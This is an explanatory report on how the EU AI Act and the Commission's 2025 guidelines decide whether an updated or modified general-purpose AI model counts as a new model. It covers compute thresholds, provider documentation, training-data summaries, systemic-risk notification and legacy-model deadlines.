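# When an updated or modified general-purpose AI model counts as a new model under the EU AI Act

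## Why does it matter whether an update is a new model?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. These companies must document each model and publish a summary of the data used to train it. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

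Lawmakers attached the duties to "a model", but developers usually produce a series of related versions rather than one finished product. A company typically runs one very large training job, tunes the result to follow instructions, releases it, corrects its faults, trains it further on code or mathematics, compresses it into a cheaper version, and sells the results under a string of version numbers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), other companies can take them and start the process again. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this makes it "difficult to clearly delineate a model". The articles of the Act contain no rule on where one model ends and the next begins. The closest text is Recital 97, part of the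 Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune these models "into new models" but sets no test for when they have done so.

Four practical matters turn on the answer:

- Whose duty it is: the original developer's, or that of whoever changed the model.
- Which papers are due: a fresh set, or a revision of the old one.
- Whether the provider must notify the Commission.
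- Which deadline applies: models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and later ones get no such grace.

Broadly, the European Commission considers a model to be the same model after further work by its own developer. An outsider who modifies the model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. In its published questions and answers, the Commission identifies these as modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute.

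### Models, providers and the market

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be used in many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. These criteria give companies nothing to measure, so the European Commission added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

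The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mainly its weights. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold is one if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

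A provider is a person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether as a download, through a software library, as a physical copy, or through an interface that lets customers' programs send requests to the model.

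A model is placed on the market when it is made available there "for the first time", so releasing version 2 counts as a new placing on the market only if version 2 is a different model from version 1. If it is, whatever duties attach to placing a model on the market arise again.

Providers have heavier duties for models that may pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect public health, security or society as a whole. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet this test once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative figure for general-purpose models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission expects the level that counts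 as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase.

### Two ways of counting compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses, set out in an annex to its guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model is one, the provider must use a cumulative count, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

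Much of the difference between the narrow and cumulative counts comes from synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. The cumulative count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to update parameters and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The narrow count is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.

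A developer that merges the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, must also count the compute used to produce those weights.

Providers may leave out the compute used for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because these diagnose the model without improving it. They may also leave out compute used for failed experiments with discarded results, exploratory research that improved the model only through what the staff learned, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt too, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

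The exclusion most likely to matter for updates is for distillation, in which one model, often a smaller one, learns to imitate the outputs of a parent model. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the distilled model's total, so the distilled model can gain much of the parent's skill while its own total stays low. The compute used to generate private data for it with the parent would still seem to count. If the developer copied the parent's weights instead, all of the parent's training compute would count as well.

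Providers may estimate compute by any method if the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission also expects them to document their assumptions. The margin can matter near a threshold, because a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within it.

One method works from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in actual use. The other works from the model's design, and for large language models of the standard dense type (those in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text) it reduces to a short formula:

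training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

One of the annex's anonymous examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the indicative threshold. Another example has 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so its compute is below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

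### The standing of the guidelines

The European Commission wrote the guidelines quickly. It held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, presented a draft to the member states on 30 June, and published the text on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties began to apply on 2 August. The Commission changed the consultation draft's compute threshold for general-purpose models after concluding that some of its reference models were non-commercial research projects and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The threshold is therefore a policy choice, and the Commission says it may change its approach again.

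The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission accepts that each case will need its own assessment. A provider that disagrees with the Commission about whether its update is a new model can ultimately argue the point before the Court. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect a dispute.

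### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year that the duties applied, a provider that misjudged whether an update was a new model did not risk a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

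The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

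On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports the remark and adds that the Commission would not discuss which model versions were available in the EU. Before anyone can recall a model, they need to know whether "the model" means a single version or every version from the same original training run.

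In most cases the provider will be the first to decide whether an update is a new model, and nobody will check that decision at the time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### A separate test for high-risk systems

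The Act's test for changes to a product already on sale applies to AI systems, not models. A system is the finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and may include a general-purpose model. If its use is sensitive enough, the system counts as high-risk and must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which it was assessed. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider.

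Whether a change counts as a substantial modification under Article 3(23) does not depend on compute. A vendor that adapts an applicant-ranking program to decide on promotions may have made a substantial modification without changing the underlying model. Further training of a model, however extensive, does not fall under Article 3(23) unless the model is part of a high-risk system. Companies that both adapt systems and train models further have to assess separately whether they have substantially modified a system and whether they have created a new model.

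The Act also treats older high-risk systems and older general-purpose models differently. High-risk systems on the market before the new rules apply to them stay largely exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Article 111(3) gives older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply and sets no condition about design changes.

### The position in December 2026

The Act has had one major amendment since the guidelines appeared. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and of a substantial modification, the 10^25 threshold, the duties of model providers, the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them, or the 2027 deadline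 for older models. Its most closely related changes widened the AI Office's supervision of AI systems that companies build on their own models and simplified how the Commission assesses codes of practice, the voluntary sets of measures that providers can use to show compliance.

There is also no sign that the Commission has revised the guidelines, so the July 2025 text appears to remain its position as of December 2026. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried only the version of 18 July 2025. A law firm's client note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives the guidelines two later dates, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. This is most likely a slip, because the rules it describes are those of the 2025 text and the second date is the original one with the year changed.

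## When does a developer's own update become a new model?

Under the European Commission's rule, a model remains the same model when its own developer updates it. The one clear exception, which the Commission implies but does not state, is a model that the developer trains again from scratch.

The rule is in paragraphs 22 to 24 of the guidelines, where the European Commission starts from the word "lifecycle" in the Act's preamble. The duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, so providers need to know when it begins and what it includes. The Commission says it begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities.

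Anything the provider then does to the model is part of the same lifecycle, and the model remains the same model. This applies whether the work happens before or after release, and whether the provider does it in-house or has another firm do it on its behalf. The provider therefore documents each model once and keeps the documents current. If the model has systemic risk, the provider assesses the risks continuously instead of starting afresh with every release.

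The Commission reads the word "model" broadly. The only reason it gives is that it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins, because development is an "iterative and interlinked process" involving techniques such as distillation, merging and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model is cheaper to run).

The broad reading also has a drawback for providers. Because the lifecycle starts with pre-training, the provider of a systemic-risk model cannot treat the unreleased stages as a separate model that the duties do not yet cover.

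The rule does not apply when another party modifies the model on its own behalf. It can be unclear who has modified the model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's interface without holding the weights. The Commission would decide this case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### The compute test in the April 2025 draft

The difficulty of drawing a boundary is a reason for a simple rule, but not necessarily for this one. The Commission could have set a numerical threshold for developers' own updates, as it did for outsiders' modifications, and its officials had proposed one. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the working document for the public consultation, distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Under this proposal, a provider could create a distinct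 model by doing another large pre-training run or by modifying an existing model heavily enough.

The AI Office measured "heavily enough" in compute, with two limits:

- For the duties that all providers share, the limit was a third of the compute at which a model counts as general-purpose. The draft put that level at 10^22 FLOP, so the limit was roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
- For the extra duties on systemic risk, the modification had to change the systemic risk significantly. The AI Office presumed this above a third of 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

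An update between the two limits would have been a distinct model for documentation but only a version for risk assessment.

Both limits were fixed amounts, whatever the size of the model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a law firm summary, describes the higher limit as a third of the computing power originally used to train the model, which is correct only for a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the limit in the draft.

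Under the lower limit of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, fairly routine updates to large models would probably have needed their own documentation and training-content summary. Using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer would reach that limit after training a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 billion more tokens, a small amount compared with the trillions used to build a model of that size.

In the final text, the Commission removed the terms "distinct model" and "model version", the sentence about another large pre-training run, and both limits for a provider's own work. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, notes that modifications by the same entity could create a new model under the draft, and that the final text adds detail on the lifecycle. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the lifecycle term new, but the AI Office had already used it in the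 draft to mark where a model begins.

The Commission explained why it raised the general-purpose threshold, but not why it dropped the compute test. The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft, particularly its focus on the large pre-training run, was "especially likely to change", but the Commission kept that focus.

Recital 97 refers to modifying or fine-tuning models "into new models". The AI Office cited those words in the draft guidelines when discussing a provider's own modifications, but the Commission's final guidelines cite them only in the part on modifications by anyone other than the original provider. Because the recital does not specify who does the modifying, a challenger could argue before the Court of Justice that it also covers the original developer.

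### Five kinds of update

The difference between the two texts is easiest to see in particular cases. The entries for the draft apply its limits as written.

| Update by the provider | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Same model, unless it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Same model |
| Long reinforcement-learning stage on an old base | Distinct model above the compute limits | Same model |
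| Fresh pre-training run sold under the old name | Distinct model | New model, by implication |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Unclear | Open |
| Merge of two of the provider's models | Unclear if they come from separate pre-training runs | Same model if they share a pre-training run, otherwise open |

The easy case is a **safety patch**, where a provider trains its released model a little further so that it refuses some dangerous kind of request. The provider is still developing the same model.

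**Reinforcement learning** is training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic or human grader rewards the good attempts. The Commission's rule covers "any subsequent development", with no upper limit, so a reinforcement-learning stage does not create a new model even if it uses more compute than pre-training did. Suppose a provider spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and later 7 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Under the draft, the result would have been a distinct model on both tests. Under the final text it is still the old model, but its cumulative compute is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to have systemic risk and moves into the stricter class. The Commission expects providers to watch for this by monitoring compute over the model's whole lifecycle.

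A **fresh pre-training run** almost certainly produces a new model. Under the Commission's rule, each lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, and a model trained from scratch does not build on the earlier run. The product's name is irrelevant. However, the final rule omits the draft's explicit sentence on this point, and Freshfields paraphrases the rule as starting the lifecycle with the "first" large pre-training run, which, read literally, would allow a second run within the same lifecycle. The Commission did not write "first", so the paraphrase is probably loose.

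The question is harder when a provider trains its old weights on several trillion more tokens of general data. This resembles a large pre-training run in scale and purpose, but it is also later development of an existing model. The guidelines do not settle which description takes precedence.

Whether **distillation** creates a new model is unsettled for a similar reason. The Commission lists it among the techniques by which a provider may develop "a model", which suggests that the parent and the distilled model can count as one model. But the distilled model may have entirely separate weights, and a developer may train them from scratch on a huge amount of text, which looks like a separate large pre-training run. The annex on compute allows for both possibilities, since providers may leave out the parent's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

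The answer can affect whether systemic-risk duties cover a distilled model. Suppose the parent was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the distilled model has a cumulative total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If they count as one model, the systemic-risk duties that already apply to the parent also cover the distilled model. If they count as two, the distilled model is well below the 10^25 threshold and the presumption does not apply to it, although its provider must document it separately.

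If a provider fine-tunes one base model for coding and again for medicine, then **merges** the two versions by averaging their weights, the result is still the same model because both versions come from a single pre-training run. If the two models come from different pre-training runs, the merged model comes from two lifecycles, and the Commission gives no rule for choosing between them or for starting a third. The annex only specifies how to count the compute. Merging models trained with 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, whichever model the result legally is.

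### Judging by behaviour instead

The main alternative is to test what the model does, regardless of its training history. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) worked out how this might be done. They wrote the paper as external experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They first considered borrowing the Act's "substantial modification" test for high-risk systems, but that test relies on an intended purpose, which general-purpose models lack.

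Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers score the original and the updated model in four broad cognitive domains, then add up the absolute differences between the scores. Mathematicians call this sum the L1 distance. Here is an invented example:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| Updated | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | |
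| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | **2** |

If the regulator had set the limit at 1.5, the updated model would count as new.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the L1 distance partly because it works well for a series of updates. Suppose a provider releases three updates, each of which raises a different score by one point. The L1 distance from the original model is then 3, while a measure that records only the largest single change would still give 1. Using the L1 distance would prevent a provider from avoiding the limit by splitting a large upgrade into several small releases, as long as the regulator kept comparing with the original.

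The other method compares the two models answer by answer. It uses CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), a measure that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the tester records how much probability each assigns to every option. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA corrects for that:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

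The result runs from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (the agreement expected of two independent models) to 1 (identical, fully confident answers). For example, if two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for matching right answers, plus a third of 0.2 × 0.2 for matching wrong answers, or about 0.65. If they agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.71. A regulator using CAPA would treat the update as a new model if it fell below a chosen threshold.

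The two methods can give opposite results. If an updated model answers every easy and medium question exactly as before but does far better on the hard ones, CAPA could remain high, because most answers are unchanged, while the capability profile rises sharply. Developers hope for roughly this kind of improvement from a major upgrade, which favours profiles as a legal test.

Pacchiardi and colleagues have other reasons to prefer profiles. The Act defines these models by their range of abilities, and a profile captures broad changes. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions, and covering a general-purpose model's uses with it would take an impractically large set of tests. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and the regulator could reuse the scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They acknowledge that profiles can miss changes in a model's tendencies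 if its capabilities stay the same. For example, an update that removed safeguards might barely alter the profile.

They set no threshold for either method, regarding that as a policy choice that would need data on how many models each possible threshold would catch. They also considered simpler stand-ins for testing, including compute, cost and the amount of training data, and concluded that experiments would be needed to check how well each one predicts a change in behaviour. Compute is clearly an imperfect stand-in, because some fine-tuning methods need much less of it than others to achieve their effect, and removing an ability from a model is far easier than adding one. Their table lists compute as not applicable to quantisation.

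A behavioural test could also count a model trained from scratch on entirely different data as the same model as its predecessor, if the two had nearly the same profile. That might be acceptable for risk assessment, but it would make little sense for the summary of training data.

### What industry objected to

Companies' recorded comments on the provider-side rule are mostly about the draft. Microsoft sent one, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024).

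Microsoft asked the Commission to require providers to update their documentation only when their own modification created a distinct model, not for every version. It argued that updating documentation for each minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements and expose sensitive information, and that outsiders making similarly small changes would face no such requirement. The Commission did not grant this. In its final rule, it treats most updates as part of the existing model but tells providers to keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. It had little choice, because Article 53 of the Act itself requires up-to-date documentation.

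Microsoft also argued, more convincingly, that adding a modification's compute to the base model's could lead companies to skip minor safety changes to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The cumulative count includes safety training, so a provider just below that threshold has a small reason to delay a safety patch.

The draft's reliance on compute drew wider criticism. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned in BSA (2025) that rigid compute thresholds created legal uncertainty. Microsoft wanted capability tests as an optional alternative. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, argued in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that a fine-tuned model should count as distinct only if it can do a significantly wider range of tasks or handle new kinds of input and output. This test would be simpler than a full capability profile, but it would miss a model that does the same tasks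 much better. The AI Office had already said in the draft that capability benchmarks were still too immature to support reliable criteria. Microsoft conceded that relying fully on benchmarks would not yet give legal certainty.

The Commission removed the compute test for providers' own updates, which addressed the complaint about uncertainty, at least for these providers. They no longer have to estimate compute or run tests to find out whether an update is a new model. In most cases, they only have to know whether they have started again with a large pre-training run.

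The most serious objection to the rule is that a release can be much more capable than its predecessor and still legally be the same model. Civil-society groups do not appear to have published a position on this point. The best reply is that the developer's duties continue even though the model is not new. This is fairly convincing for a model with systemic risk, because the Commission expects thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions in the model's lifecycle.

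It is less convincing for models below that class, whose providers have no duty under Chapter V to assess systemic risk. A series of upgrades could make such a model much more capable while its compute stayed under 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could then designate it as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, but only if someone noticed the change. If the base model is old enough for the August 2027 deadline, its upgrades share that deadline, however large they are.

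## What must a provider document, publish and notify after an update?

A provider must revise its documentation even when an update leaves the model legally the same. If the update creates a new model, the provider must start a new set of documents, and the deadlines often differ. The last two rows of this table concern only the most powerful models.

| Duty | Update to the same model | New model |
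|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Revise it and keep the old version | Complete it by release |
| Copyright policy | Apply it to the new training | Apply it from the start (an existing policy will do) |
| Training-content summary | Revise it every six months, or sooner after a major change in the data | Publish it by release |
| Systemic-risk assessment | Continue it, and repeat it in full after a material change | Complete it before release |
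| Notification to the Commission | Only when the model first reaches the threshold | Whenever the model reaches the threshold |

Much of the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's lifecycle.

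### Documentation and copyright

Providers must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and must give a shorter set of information to companies that build the model into their own products. The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) commits signatories to revising the documentation when they release an updated version of the same model, and to keeping the earlier documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. Since a later version is not a new placing on the market, the ten years seem to run from the first release. A provider that replaces its documentation in year eight would then have to keep the old copy for only two more years.

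The chapter includes a standard form on which the provider enters a document version number, the names of all the public versions the document covers, and any earlier general-purpose models that the current model modifies. After a small update, the provider may only need to add a version name. After a larger one, it would also have to revise the entries on the training process, the data and the energy used.

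Signatories must give downstream companies the current information without waiting for a request. This matters to a company whose product depends on, for example, the maximum length of text the model accepts, which is an entry on the form. If a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider has 14 days to answer, except in unusual circumstances. Downstream companies can also complain to the AI Office, which, according to Mätzler, has opened a reporting channel for them.

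Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet certain conditions, but not if the model has systemic risk. An update that takes an open model over 10^25 FLOP can therefore end its exemption.

The copyright policy needs less work after an update. It describes how the provider complies with EU copyright law, including how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. A provider can write one policy for all its models but must apply it throughout each model's lifecycle, so the policy also covers any web pages that the provider scrapes for an update. Signatories also undertake to keep the policy up to date, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes.

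### The training-content summary

Providers, including those of open-source models, must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. Providers list the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources, and state whether they trained on users' data or on the output of other models. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

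If a provider trains its model further on data that changes its training-data summary, it must revise the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" update. The Commission does not define that phrase. Starting to train on users' conversations would probably qualify, because it changes the provider's answer to one of the form's yes-or-no questions, but adding another month of pages from the same websites probably would not.

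A provider must publish the summary for a new model by the day of release, but has up to six months to revise it for an update if the change in data is modest. The provider therefore gains some time by classifying such a release as an update.

Several models or versions can share a training-data summary only if its content would be identical for each of them, and the provider must name every one it covers. If the content differs but the versions derive from a model already on the market, each version's summary need only describe the extra training data and link to the original model's summary. The Commission applies this to "models or model versions" without defining a version, so a provider that fine-tunes its model for coding can write the same short supplement whether the result is a new model or a new version.

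The form also makes identical summaries easier to achieve because it has only three size bands for text. The top band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens, so a provider would tick the same box for a model trained on 12 trillion tokens and one trained on 30 trillion.

The provider of a distilled model must name the general-purpose model that generated the training data, if that model is on the market, and link to its summary if one exists. Readers can then trace the data to the model that generated it, even though the guidelines do not settle whether the two models count as one.

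### Models with systemic risk

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how signatories keep assessing the risks of models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report justifying their view that the risks are acceptable. The report describes every version on the market, including how their risks and safeguards differ.

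After that, signatories run lighter tests at points they have chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute. They must repeat the full assessment and revise the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. The examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, through further training, new tools or more computing power while it runs;
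- a material change in how people use it;
- a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model;
- better test methods, or other developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Some of these changes involve no training. A provider that gives an existing model control of a computer may have to reassess its risks even though the weights are the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues favoured a similar behavioural test for identifying new models, but here the test determines only when a provider reassesses risk.

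A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the reassessment and the revised report before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access to the revised report within five business days of approving it internally. Providers acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if they send an interim report immediately. For its most capable models, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

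Samwald and colleagues allow lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, three conditions apply:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin.
- The provider knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

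The provider can then skip the external evaluations, the six-monthly reports and the public version of the Model Report. A safety patch or a smaller, cheaper version could qualify, but a major upgrade generally could not. Providers may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

A reference model must normally have passed the full assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication can be used as a reference without it if the provider knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception leaves a gap, because a signatory could justify lighter treatment of an update by comparing it with a model that nobody had assessed under the Code.

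### When an update triggers notification

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to plan their computing resources in advance anyway.

Suppose a provider releases a model after pre-training it with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A year later it plans an update, using reinforcement learning and private synthetic data:

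| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The updated model is legally the same model, but the provider must now notify the Commission. It has two weeks from when it knows that the update will pass the threshold, which is probably when it approves the plan. It must report the total compute to two significant figures (here 1.1 × 10^25) and explain how it made the estimate. If the provider had used publicly accessible synthetic data, the total would have stayed at 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold.

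The Commission's instruction to monitor compute over the entire lifecycle implies that training still counts towards cumulative compute after a model goes on sale. A provider might object that Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve the model "prior to deployment", and that this model was already on sale. The Commission could reply that the training took place before the updated version was deployed.

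The stricter duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold, even if the provider contests the classification. The provider in this example could reasonably argue that its model is not among the most advanced, since the Commission considers both test results and how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It could not argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to escape the classification. If the Commission accepted the first argument, the provider would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts, so a later update could reopen the question. If the provider failed to notify at all, the Commission could itself designate the model and fine the provider.

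Signatories must also complete a safety framework, a general plan for managing these risks, within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The provider in the example cannot meet the second deadline, because its model has been on the market for a year. Samwald and colleagues do not address this case.

### Models from before August 2025

All of these deadlines differ for older "legacy" models, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In paragraph 109 of the guidelines, the European Commission adds that this "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in 2026 therefore appears to share the 2027 deadline if it comes from a pre-training run whose first version was on the market in July 2025.

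The sentence could also mean only that the duties, once they apply, cover the model's whole history. The result would probably be the same, because Article 111(3) sets the deadline for the model and the Commission considers later versions the same model.

Providers of legacy models also do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if doing so is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and training-content summary.

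The transition rule gives developers a reason to keep building on an old base model. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in October 2026. One continued training a base model from June 2025, while the other pre-trained a model from scratch. The second company must have its documentation and summary ready on the day of release, along with its risk assessment if the model has systemic risk. The first company appears to have another ten months. If its update takes the model over 10^25 FLOP, it may be able to delay the notification too.

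The incentive is probably modest, since an old base model may be less competitive and its provider will eventually have to produce the paperwork anyway. It also weakens as August 2027 approaches. Some companies have chosen not to wait. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of a prior model, which would make it hard to claim the later deadline. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists summaries published by Microsoft for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two models from 2023.

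More seriously, outsiders often cannot tell which models are legacy models. The AI Accountability Lab lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that should have a summary but do not. Anthropic released it in early August 2025, days after the duties began, as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, released that May. If both models come from the same pre-training run, Anthropic appears to have until August 2027 to publish the summary. Otherwise, the summary is more than a year late.

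### What providers have published

For most of the first year, the largest developers did not publish proper training-data summaries even for models that were clearly new. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series. All three companies had signed the Code, but each had published only a short passage about training data in other model documents. Open Future suspected that each was waiting for another company to publish first, since the Commission could not yet impose fines.

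In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no training data summaries. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that only four providers had published summaries at around that time, all for small or open-source models. OpenAI's first summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are dated 30 and 29 July, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

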